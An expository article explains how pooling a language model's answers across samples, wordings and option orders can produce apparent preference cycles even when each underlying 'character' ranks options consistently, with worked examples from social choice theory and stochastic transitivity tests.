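# Apparent intransitivity from pooling consistent characters in language model choice data

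## What transitivity means when answers vary

A chooser has transitive preferences if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. Psychologists and economists have tested people for transitivity for decades, because only transitive preferences fit a ranking. Researchers now test large language models in the same way, by asking them many pairwise questions and looking for cycles, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. A language model does not always give the same answer to the same question, so most of these studies combine many answers into one figure per pair before looking for cycles. A cycle in the combined figures may mean that the model has no consistent ranking, or that the figures combine answers from several consistent rankings.

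Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. They repeatedly asked the model which of two people it would sacrifice, using questions from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it also strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking of the three people fits all three results.

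It is less obvious what is inconsistent here. Each reply dealt with only two people, so no single reply contains a circle. The circle appears when the researchers count the replies, which they collected under four wordings and in both orders of presentation. The model may have no ranking of the three people, or its ranking may change with the wording. Or each reply may follow a sensible ranking, but not always the same one. The three majorities could look the same in all of these cases.

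### Rankings and utility scales

A preference relation records, for any two options, which one the chooser prefers. It is complete if it includes either a preference or indifference for every pair. Most experiments use forced choice, where the respondent must name exactly one of the two options. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, note that this format imposes completeness and rules out ties by design, whatever the respondent thinks. That leaves transitivity to test. Transitive forced choices form a linear order, a complete ranking without ties.

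With three options there are three pairs and eight possible sets of answers. Six are linear orders and two are cycles, one in each direction. Transitivity becomes a much stricter condition as options are added. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) used seven options, which form 21 pairs and allow 2,097,152 sets of answers. Only 5,040 of these, or 0.24 percent, are transitive.

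Any linear order can be written as a utility scale, which gives each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher one. The order x, y, z could get the numbers 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, −5, because a ranking fixes only the order of the numbers, not the distances between them. A cycle has no such scale, because it would need u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x). This is one reason researchers take cycles seriously. Another is the "money pump", a series of trades by which someone could exploit a cycle. Wasson and colleagues regard an ordering as the minimum a model must show before anyone credits it with weighing moral values against each other. They add that an ordering is not proof of such weighing, because a process with no moral content could also produce one.

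### From single answers to choice probabilities

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) observe in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that transitivity is a deterministic statement and is hard to test on a system whose responses vary.

Models' answers vary considerably. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations rating-scale questions about healthcare decisions, ten times each. Models gave their most common answer in a median of 63 to 84 percent of trials, depending on the question. For two-way choices, *BiAxisBias* (2026) reports variation from chance and from wording separately. The choice changed at least once across three identical calls in 6.3 percent of 320 cases. Across three differently worded but equivalent questions, it changed in 10.5 percent of the same cases on average, and across five wordings it changed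 in 17.1 percent of a larger set of 1,600.

Even occasional errors produce cycles when each pair is judged only once. Suppose a chooser has the fixed ranking x, y, z and answers each question wrongly one time in ten, independently of the others. It gives the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the opposite cycle with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. It therefore produces a cycle in 9 percent of triples, although its ranking never changes. A chooser that flips a coin each time produces a cycle in 25 percent of triples, and one round of answers is not enough to distinguish the two choosers.

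Researchers therefore work with choice probabilities. P(x,y) is the probability that the chooser picks x when offered x and y; under forced choice, P(y,x) is 1 − P(x,y). Under the simplest convention, x is preferred to y when P(x,y) is above one half, and the answers of GPT-OSS 20B form a cycle in this sense. Regenwetter and colleagues note that data of the same form can come from many respondents who each answer once or from one respondent who answers many times. Experimenters who test people know which of these produced their data, but whether a language model's repeated answers come from one respondent is one of the points in dispute.

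There are two ways to obtain P(x,y) from a language model.

**Repeated sampling** asks the model the same question many times, as one might ask a human subject. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, describe two states of the world, labeled A and B, and ask the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They repeat the question in both orders and take the share of replies for each option. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, did this for all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios. The method works with any model that returns text, including models that write out their reasoning before they answer, but it needs many calls. If the true P(x,y) is 0.6, a sample of 20 answers will still show a majority for y about one time in eight. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, so even 20 answers per pair take 24,500 calls.

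**Reading first-token probabilities** avoids the sampling and takes only one query per question. A language model writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Wasson and colleagues labelled their two options 1 and 2, so that the first token of the reply expressed the whole choice. They read the probabilities of the two labels and rescaled them to sum to one. If the model puts 0.54 on "1", 0.44 on "2" and 0.02 on everything else, the choice probability is 0.54 / 0.98, or about 0.55. The two labels took up at least 98.4 percent of the probability on average in every model, so the rescaling changed the probabilities little.

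The probabilities come from a softmax, a formula that converts the model's internal scores for the tokens, called logits, into numbers that sum to one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) describes how a setting called temperature enters the formula. For two labels with logits a and b and temperature τ, the rescaled probability of the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/τ)). If a is 1 greater than b, this probability is 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2. An estimate of P(x,y) from sampling therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model.

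First-token readings also have limits. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that most commercial providers disclose only the few most probable tokens. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which provides no distribution, and switch off reasoning in the models they tested. The first token may also be a poor guide to what the model would go on to write. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that it "heavily misrepresents the text output" of models trained to follow instructions, especially where a refusal is likely. Later work reviewed in *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) found a larger mismatch in models that follow instructions less well, and found that text answers were more stable when the options were reordered. First-token readings can still be useful, but a cycle or ranking found in them may not hold for the model's text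 answers.

### What goes into one number

Pooling means combining answers from different samples, prompts, option orders or items into one choice probability per pair. Studies differ in how much they pool.

| Study | Method | What one choice probability combines |
|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | Repeated sampling | Four wordings, both option orders, several samples of each |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Repeated sampling | Both option orders, several samples |
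| Autenrieth | Repeated sampling | Both option orders, all repetitions |
| Song and colleagues | Repeated sampling | Both option orders, ten random seeds; six question formats stay separate |
| Wasson and colleagues | First-token probabilities | Nothing in the main analysis; six sets of items and both orders in a second one |

Pooling over samples of an identical prompt is the mildest form, since only the random draw differs. Pooling over option order can hide clear preferences. Suppose that for some pair a model picks whichever option comes first 80 percent of the time and has no other leaning. Each order alone shows a clear preference, but the preferred option changes with the order, so the pooled rate is 50 percent for each option. Researchers pool both orders to cancel this bias, but the result looks the same as indifference even though the model was not indifferent in either order.

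Wording can do more than add noise, because different wordings may lead a model to apply different criteria. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared many phrasings and concluded that the phrasing switches particular preferences on or off. When asked which of two names, cities or numbers it would "put first", the model overwhelmingly answered in alphabetical or numerical order. That is a valid ranking, but averaging over wordings mixes it with the rankings that other wordings produce.

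The majority option across wordings can also depend on the temperature. Suppose three wordings produce logit gaps of +3, −0.5 and −0.5, where a positive gap favours x over y. At temperature 1, the probabilities of choosing x are 0.95, 0.38 and 0.38, with a mean of 0.57, so x has the majority. At temperature 0.25, they are almost 1, 0.12 and 0.12, with a mean of 0.41, so y has the majority. The preferred option within each wording is the same at both temperatures.

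Pooling over items is the most extreme form of pooling. Wasson and colleagues studied how models rank moral principles such as physical care and loyalty, using six short scenes to represent each principle. In one set, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and an ambassador jokes abroad about his countrymen's stupidity. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler and a mayor praises the neighbouring town. Averaging over the sets gives one probability for "care against loyalty", a comparison that no prompt contained.

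### One scale with noise

The usual way to summarise choice probabilities assumes a single ranking and puts the variation down to noise. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score θ and makes the choice probability a logistic function of the difference:

P(x,y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(x) − θ(y))))

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for x, y and z, P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both 0.73 and P(x,z) is 0.88. The odds are 2.72 to 1 for x over y and for y over z, and they multiply to give 7.39 to 1 for x over z.

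The Thurstone model gives each option a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ², draws one value for each option, and picks the option with the higher draw. If the draws are independent,

P(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With means of 1 and 0 and both variances equal to 1, P(x,y) is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. If y's variance rises to 9, the probability falls to Φ(1/√10), or 0.62, although the means have not moved. Mazeika and colleagues estimate a mean and a variance for every option. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits only the means, from first-token probabilities, and fixes every variance at 1.

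Under both models, the option with the higher score or mean wins more than half the time, so a majority cycle can appear only through sampling noise. Fitting a model to circular data still produces scores. For example, if x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with probability two thirds, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair.

Although the Bradley–Terry formula has the same form as the softmax, generating text with a softmax does not guarantee that a language model has a utility scale. The softmax compares two labels within one prompt, and an option can have a different score in the next prompt. The logit gaps could therefore be +1 for x over y, +1 for y over z and +1 for z over x. Fixed scores could not produce these gaps, because their differences must sum to zero around any cycle. Buchanan and Foster, who interpret logits as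 utilities, say that transitivity and their other axioms do not follow from the architecture, and they test them separately.

### Several characters

Chawla and colleagues propose a different source for the variation. A model may answer as one of several characters, or personas, each a consistent set of dispositions with its own ranking. Their reasons are that the training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and that later training combines feedback from many annotators, who may judge the same comparison by different standards. They call this a "parliament of thoughts". The idea has precedents. Andreas argued in 2022 that a language model is an ensemble of agents, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) takes up this argument and assumes that one sampled conversation might correspond to one agent.

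This is a hypothesis about behaviour, not about what happens inside a model. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the choices look *as if* they came from several orderings, and they concede that the orderings they infer have not been independently validated. The argument from training data is suggestive at best, because many authors with many values could just as well leave a model with one blended score per option, which is the single noisy scale again. The measurements do not all favour characters either. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, only 13 of 60 sets of choices were compatible with any mixture of rankings.

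If P(x,y) is 0.6, the model may have one character that leans slightly towards x every time, or two characters, one that always picks x and gives six answers in ten, and another that always picks y. A single pair cannot distinguish these explanations, because their predictions differ only for several pairs taken together.

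## How consistent characters add up to a cycle

Majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a complete and consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues recount that Ramon Llull made this point in the thirteenth century in his work on church elections. Condorcet formalised it in the eighteenth, and it is now known as Condorcet's paradox. The same arithmetic applies if the "voters" are different characters that a single language model answers as.

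### Three characters

Suppose a model answers as one of three characters, each with a fixed ranking of the options x, y and z. The table gives each character's share of the answers and its choice from each pair.

| Ranking | Share of answers | x or y? | y or z? | z or x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.40 | x | y | x |
| y, z, x | 0.35 | y | y | z |
| z, x, y | 0.25 | x | z | z |

Pooling the answers gives

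P(x,y) = 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65
P(y,z) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75
P(z,x) = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60

All three are above one half, so the pooled preferences form the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x. None of the characters has such a cycle, so this is a simple case of apparent intransitivity.

Exactly one character disagrees with each link of the cycle, so the three probabilities are 1 − 0.35, 1 − 0.25 and 1 − 0.40. All three exceed one half exactly when every weight is below one half. If one character supplies more than half of the answers, the pooled majorities follow its ranking. The opposite cycle cannot occur, because it would need all three weights to be above one half.

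The chance of a cycle in a single round of three questions depends on when the character changes. If one character answers all three questions, the round never contains a cycle. If the model draws a new character for each question, the round contains the cycle above with probability 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.29 and the opposite one with probability 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.035. A model made up entirely of consistent characters can therefore produce a cycle in 33 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for a chooser that flips a coin for each question.

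### From 0.60 to "always"

Many studies reduce each choice probability to a winner before they look for cycles. This majority rule discards the size of the majority, so a 0.60 probability of choosing z over x counts the same as a probability of 1.00. The resulting cycle looks like a flat contradiction, even though 40% of the answers in one of its three comparisons went the other way.

Taking the model's most likely answer has the same effect. At temperature 0, a model always gives the answer with the highest probability. If it chooses x over y with probability 0.65, y over z with probability 0.75 and z over x with probability 0.60, then at temperature 0 it will make all three choices every time, producing a cycle. A cycle that repeats at temperature 0 is therefore no evidence that any single character has cyclic preferences.

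Intermediate settings exaggerate the cycle less. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds of each choice, which changes the three probabilities to 0.78, 0.90 and 0.69. Taking the majority of three independent answers, a common way to make model outputs more reliable, changes the original probabilities to 0.72, 0.84 and 0.65. In both cases the sum rises above 2, the maximum for any set of consistent characters when each answer comes from one of them.

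### How strong a pooled cycle can be

A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle, because a ranking that agreed with all three would itself be a cycle. The rankings in any mix therefore agree with at most two links on average, so the probabilities of the three links add up to at most 2, and the smallest is at most 2/3.

The same argument applies to longer cycles. A ranking can agree with at most n − 1 of the n links in an n-item cycle, so the weakest link cannot exceed (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 for four items and 0.90 for ten. The weakest link reaches this limit when n equally weighted characters each start the same circular list at a different item. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the three-item version as its example of the paradox, with three groups of equal size producing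 three majorities of exactly two thirds.

A strong cycle can therefore rule out a mix of rankings, but a weak one does not show that there are several characters. A single chooser with noisy utilities can also produce a cycle if the noise has a different shape for each option. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate this with dice. Suppose the utility of x is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, that of y 1, 6 or 8, and that of z 3, 5 or 7, with independent draws. All three have a mean of 5, yet x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with probability 5/9. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models rule out such cycles because of the noise they assume.

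Independent noise limits the strength of a cycle more tightly than a mix of rankings does. Makhijani and Ugander cite a 1965 result by Trybula that, under independent noise, the weakest link can be at most 0.618 for three options, 2/3 for four, and never above 3/4 for any number. A three-item cycle whose weakest link is 0.65 could therefore come from several characters but not from independent utilities. Few studies could distinguish the two, since an estimate of 0.65 from 100 answers has a standard error of almost 0.05.

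### Two characters

Two fully decisive characters, which always choose according to their rankings, cannot produce a strict cycle. If one has more than half the weight, its ranking decides every pair. If they have equal weights, an option wins a pair only when both characters prefer it, and otherwise the pair is tied. A strict cycle would then have to appear in both characters' rankings, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

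Characters need not be decisive, however. A character may have a clear ranking but choose between close options almost at random, as a Bradley–Terry chooser does. Two characters are then enough:

| | Weight | P(x,y) | P(y,z) | P(x,z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive character, ranking x, y, z | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graded character, ranking z, y, x | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.155 |
| Pooled | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

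The graded character follows the Bradley–Terry model. Its odds are 3 to 7 for x over y and for y over z, so its odds for x over z are their product, 9 to 49, or a probability of 0.155. Pooling gives probabilities of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.51 for x over y and for y over z, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.155 = 0.41 for x over z. In the pooled data, x therefore beats y, y beats z, and z beats x with probability 0.59.

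The two characters rank the options in exactly opposite orders, and the cycle comes from differences in how strong their preferences are. The decisive character's preference is equally strong in every pair, while the graded character's is weak between neighbouring options and strong between the two extremes. The pooled choices therefore follow the decisive minority's ranking on neighbouring pairs and the graded majority's ranking on the extreme pair.

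Such cycles are weak. If the first character is decisive and the second spaces its options evenly, the weakest link is at most about 0.55, which it reaches when the decisive character has a weight of about 0.36. In the example above, the weakest link is 0.51, and a researcher would need about 10,000 answers per pair for that to be two standard errors above one half. Two characters of this kind are therefore a poor explanation for strong cycles found with a few dozen answers per pair.

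At equal weights, two Bradley–Terry characters cannot produce a cycle at all. Let d₁ be the first character's score difference between x and y, d₂ the second character's, and σ the logistic function. The pooled probability is

P(x,y) = ½σ(d₁) + ½σ(d₂)

This exceeds one half when σ(d₁) > 1 − σ(d₂). Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂) and σ is increasing, the condition is d₁ > −d₂, or d₁ + d₂ > 0. The option with the higher total score in each pair therefore wins, so the pooled majorities follow the ranking by total score. The proof uses only the fact that σ is symmetric and increasing, so it also covers two Thurstone characters whose utilities all have the same variance.

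A similar argument shows that an additive bias towards the first option cannot create a cycle if researchers use both orders equally often. Suppose a model has a single score for each option but adds a bonus b to whichever comes first. If x's score exceeds y's by d before the bonus, the difference is d + b when x comes first and d − b when y does. Averaging the two orders equally gives a majority for x exactly when d is positive, whatever the size of b, and even if b differs from pair to pair. Pooling four wordings can still create a cycle, because three or more characters can form one even at equal weights.

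### Which patterns are possible

With enough characters, any set of pairwise majorities is possible. David McGarvey proved this in 1953 with a construction that adds two characters for each pair of options. If a should beat b, the first character ranks a first, b second and the other options after them. The second ranks the other options first, in reverse order, followed by a and then b. Both characters prefer a to b, but they rank every other pair in opposite orders, so they cancel out on those pairs. Repeating this for all pairs gives the desired majorities. For the cycle x, y, z, the construction yields Condorcet's three rankings, each held by two characters.

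At most 42 consistent characters, two for each pair, are needed to produce any set of pooled majorities among the seven moral principles that Wasson and colleagues studied. A list of pairwise winners can therefore never refute the hypothesis that a model has several characters, but the sizes of the majorities can, because of the limits derived above. With n options, McGarvey's construction gives each winner a majority of 1/2 + 1/(n(n − 1)), which shrinks from 0.67 for three options to 0.52 for seven and 0.5004 for fifty.

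Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences are transitive, ties aside, and so contain no cycles if the voters' rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The usual example is political positions from left to right.

Three options are enough to show why this works. If y is in the middle, no single-peaked voter ranks it last, so the only possible ranking with x above y is x, y, z. If x beats y, more than half of the voters must hold that ranking, so x also beats z. This rules out a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The same reasoning with x and z swapped rules out the opposite cycle. In Condorcet's example, each option comes last in one ranking, so no ordering of the options on a line makes all three rankings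 single-peaked.

Checking three options at a time is enough, because any longer majority cycle contains a cycle of three, as Liu and colleagues prove. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and the cycle continues through other options back to a. If c beats a, then a, b and c already form a cycle. If a beats c, dropping b leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

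Black's result does not rule out pooled cycles when characters are graded. The two characters in the earlier example rank the options x, y, z and z, y, x. Both rankings are single-peaked with y in the middle, yet the characters produce a cycle. Finding that all of a model's characters differ along a single dimension, such as caution, would therefore exclude pooled cycles only if the characters were also decisive.

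### How often cycles occur

How often cycles occur depends on how the characters' rankings are distributed. Social choice theorists often start from "impartial culture", where each voter draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three voters and three options there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle occurs in the 12 combinations (5.6 percent) where the voters hold Condorcet's three rankings, or the reverse of each, in any order. As the number of voters grows, the probability rises toward 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 8.8 percent.

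Liu and colleagues instead varied the shares of the six possible rankings at random, and found cycles in about 6 percent of cases.

These figures are for a single triple. With 50 options there are 19,600 triples, so three random rankings will on average produce about 1,090 cycles. A test that asks only whether there is any cycle at all becomes almost certain to find one as options are added. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this for the people whose judgments developers use to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare a model's responses, and developers train a "reward model" that gives each response a score. Liu and colleagues show that, ties aside, some set of scores matches all the majority preferences if and only if these contain no cycle. They then show that, for n responses and at least three annotators with random rankings,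 the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast.

The result extends to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each annotator builds a ranking from the top by drawing responses one after another, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights λ. The result holds if all the weights lie between two positive bounds, with constants that also depend on the bounds and on the number of annotators.

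The theorem supports a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models fail, with high probability, to capture human preferences. It concerns simulated annotators and does not measure how often cycles occur in real training data. The bounds on the weights also keep the responses similar in quality however many there are, so some pairs are always closely matched. Under the Luce model, a random annotator prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population as a whole has no cycles. Cycles arise because a limited panel of annotators does not represent the population exactly, and for a fixed set of responses with different weights they disappear as the panel grows.

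A cycle also need not affect which option comes first. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the first three form a cycle, with majorities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.54, and the fourth beats all three.

Real rankings produce fewer cycles than random ones. Makhijani and Ugander counted cyclic triples in seven elections, in ratings of 100 jokes, and in match results between characters in a fighting game. The table shows their counts as shares, alongside the theoretical figures.

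| Source | Share of triples that are cyclic |
|---|---|
| Coin flips for each pair | 25% |
| Many random rankings | 8.8% |
| Three random rankings | 5.6% |
| Seven elections, 10 to 16 candidates each | 1.7% (29 of 1,757) |
| Ratings of 100 jokes | 0.06% (90 of 161,700) |
| Fighting game, 35 characters | 7.3% (476 of 6,545) |

The elections and the jokes are the relevant comparison for characters, because each individual gave a ranking and every cycle must therefore come from pooling. One election had 18 cyclic triples out of 286, or 6.3 percent, and three others had none. The fighting game's cycles, by contrast, have no individual rankings behind them. They resemble rock-paper-scissors, where one fighter's strengths match another's weaknesses.

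People share many tastes, and shared tastes make cycles rarer. If a language model's characters also agree on most comparisons, pooling their choices should produce few cycles, mostly among options that the characters rank differently. Cycles in a quarter of all triples would need another explanation, such as near-random answers.

### A vote within one person

The best-known human example comes from Kenneth May's 1954 paper *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns*. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was very intelligent, plain and well off; y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor; and z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The students preferred x to y by 39 to 23, y to z by 57 to 5, and z to x by 33 to 29.

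The group therefore had a cycle, but May also had each student's own answers, and 17 students had the same cycle individually. The other 45 students preferred y to x by 23 to 22, y to z by 40 to 5, and x to z by 29 to 16, which gives the ranking y, x, z. The group's cycle disappears without the 17 inconsistent students, so it was not just an effect of pooling consistent ones.

May explains the cycle as a majority vote among criteria within one person. The partners rank x, y, z by intelligence, y, z, x by looks, and z, x, y by wealth, which are Condorcet's three rankings. A student who chooses the partner that is better on two of the three criteria will always prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

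Makhijani and Ugander turned this idea into a statistical model. Each option has a score on three dimensions. When two options meet, the model compares them on each dimension with some random noise, and the option that wins at least two of the comparisons is chosen. If an option wins the three comparisons with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its overall probability of winning is

p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₁p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

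With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, this comes to 0.83. If each of three options has the advantage over the next on two dimensions, all three links of the cycle can have a probability of 0.83. Makhijani and Ugander prove that larger score differences can bring the probability of every link as close to 1 as desired, for cycles of any length.

The weakest link of a three-item cycle cannot exceed 2/3 when a single character gives each answer, but it can reach 1 when the characters vote on each answer. With voting, the cycle is in the model's actual choices rather than a result of how the researcher combined the data. Calling a language model a "parliament" leaves open whether a different member answers each question or all the members vote on every question.

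Makhijani and Ugander also show that models of this kind are hard to fit. The Bradley–Terry model's choice probabilities are log-concave in the scores, which makes its log-likelihood concave, so a fitting program cannot get stuck on a lower peak. They prove that no model with log-concave choice probabilities can represent a cycle. In a cycle, x is chosen over y, y over z and z over x, each with probability above one half. Averaging the scores across these three comparisons gives an option compared with itself, which has a probability of exactly one half. Log-concavity would require this probability to be at least the geometric mean of the other three, which is above one half. Fits of models that allow cycles therefore need to be checked for similar results from different starting points, as Makhijani and Ugander did with five runs per model.

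### A dispute over an aggregation artifact

Researchers who run human experiments may pool several kinds of trial without regarding them as different. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) had 28 people watch two streams of nine bars side by side and choose the stream with the higher average. In some trials the averages were equal, but one stream had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. The researchers built three streams so that A had this advantage over B, B over C, and C over A. Participants chose A over B with probability 0.61, B over C with 0.63 and C over A with 0.62.

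Tsetsos and colleagues explain this by "selective integration", in which people give less weight to whichever bar is shorter at each moment. As a result, a stream that loses often by small margins ends up with a lower total than one that loses rarely but by large margins. On this account, the value a person assigns to one stream depends on the stream beside it, so a single person's choices can form a real cycle.

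The three probabilities add up to 1.86, which is below 2, so a mix of consistent rankings could also have produced them. They pool choices from 28 people over 40 or 60 different triplets of streams per person, and each person saw each comparison within a triplet only once. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledged that this design was unsuitable for a rigorous test and ran another experiment with 21 people. In that experiment, the bars stood for a job candidate's scores on three named dimensions, and each person saw the same three candidates many times. Eleven people had a statistically significant majority cycle. Three also violated the triangle inequality, which requires the three probabilities in a cycle to add up to at most 2.

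Davis-Stober, Park, Brown and Regenwetter replied in the same journal with a 2016 letter, *Reported violations of rationality may be aggregation artifacts*. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) write in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al* that Davis-Stober and colleagues attribute the cycles to aggregating different types of trial, and suggest that a model in which each option's value does not depend on its competitor might explain the data.

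The second experiment shows how this could happen. The order of the three dimensions varied at random from trial to trial, and Tsetsos and colleagues found that people gave more weight to recent bars. Suppose candidate A scores 3, 2 and 1 on the three dimensions, B scores 2, 1 and 3, and C scores 1, 3 and 2. The totals are equal, so a person who weighs the dimensions equally is indifferent. But suppose the person remembers only the last dimension shown. The ranking is A, B, C when the first dimension comes last, C, A, B when the second does, and B, C, A when the third does. Each presentation order gives a consistent ranking, but pooling all the orders gives a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. A milder fading of memory, in which each dimension counts for a fixed fraction of the one shown after it, has the same effect when there is no other noise.

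Tsetsos and colleagues rejected the letter's analysis as misleading, and some evidence supports them. The models they fitted to the original data already allowed for fading memory, and the fits still showed selective integration. People also preferred streams with more variable bars, as selective integration predicts. The triangle inequality gives them less support. Fading memory with consistent rankings cannot violate it, but only three of 21 people violated it, and a test at the usual 5 percent level would produce about one such result by chance. Tsetsos and colleagues object that the test is conservative and misses weaker but real cycles. This is true, but pooling could also explain any cycle too weak to violate the inequality.

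*Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* (Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober, 2021) argues more broadly that people who all satisfy one theory of choice can look, as a group, as though they satisfied a rival theory. Collecting more data does not help, because it only makes the estimates of the pooled probabilities more precise. Researchers have to separate the data. In the candidate experiment, they can analyse each order of the dimensions on its own, because the computer determined the order. With a language model, they can separate the answers by wording and option order, but they have no record of which character gave which answer.

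## Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

If researchers cannot tell which character gave which answer, they have to test the pooled choice probabilities themselves. The usual tests are three conditions known as stochastic transitivity, each of which sets a lower limit on P(x,z). They apply to any three options for which P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least one half:

- Weak: P(x,z) ≥ 1/2
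- Moderate: P(x,z) ≥ the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z)
- Strong: P(x,z) ≥ the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z)

If P(x,y) is 0.6 and P(y,z) is 0.8, P(x,z) must be at least 0.5 under the weak condition, 0.6 under the moderate and 0.8 under the strong. Data that meet the strong condition therefore also meet the other two. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, use a slightly stricter moderate condition, under which P(x,z) may equal the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z) only if all three probabilities are equal. No finite set of data can distinguish the two versions.

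Three probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 satisfy the weak condition 75 percent of the time, the moderate condition 50 percent and the strong condition 25 percent. The differences between the conditions grow with the number of options. He and Natenzon found that the moderate condition allows less than a quarter of what the weak condition allows for four options, and less than a seventeenth for five.

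In the earlier three-character example, the pooled probabilities were P(x,y) = 0.65, P(y,z) = 0.75 and P(z,x) = 0.60. These form a cycle, so the conditions apply from three starting points:

| Order | First two probabilities | Third probability | Weak minimum | Moderate minimum | Strong minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.65, 0.75 | P(x,z) = 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| y, z, x | 0.75, 0.60 | P(y,x) = 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
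| z, x, y | 0.60, 0.65 | P(z,y) = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

All three conditions fail from every starting point, although each character has a consistent ranking.

With different weights, the same characters can meet the weak condition. If the rankings x, y, z and y, z, x and z, x, y have weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, then P(x,y) is 0.75, P(y,z) is 0.85 and P(x,z) is 0.60. The majorities follow the ranking x, y, z, but P(x,z) is too low for the moderate condition. No weights can meet that condition if all three characters have some weight. Only the first character prefers x to z, while the first and third prefer x to y and the first and second prefer y to z, so P(x,z) is always the lowest of the three. The same argument applies if another character has the majority.

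### What a violation of the weak condition shows

The psychologist Amos Tversky made the weak condition the standard test of human transitivity in 1969. He counted x as preferred to y if a person chose x over y in most trials. The condition holds exactly when there is a utility scale u such that P(x,y) ≥ 1/2 if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y). If the condition is violated, no single ranking predicts all the majority choices.

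A violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not show that the chooser ever had an intransitive preference. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time, he offers her two of three places: the alumni center, the library and the coffee shop. She is offered each pair 30 times, and she chooses the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times.

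The adviser always picks the place closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni center, on Wednesdays next to the library and on Fridays near the coffee shop. Distance gives a consistent ranking on each day, but the three rankings are those of Condorcet's paradox, so her choices form a cycle when pooled across days.

Jim's friend Bob has an adviser who chooses the alumni center over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. These choices meet the weak condition and look more sensible, but distance cannot explain them because the three probabilities in the cycle exceed the limit of 2 for consistent rankings. He chooses the coffee shop over the alumni center 30 percent of the time, so they sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. With the other two probabilities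 unchanged, he would have to choose the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time to stay within the limit.

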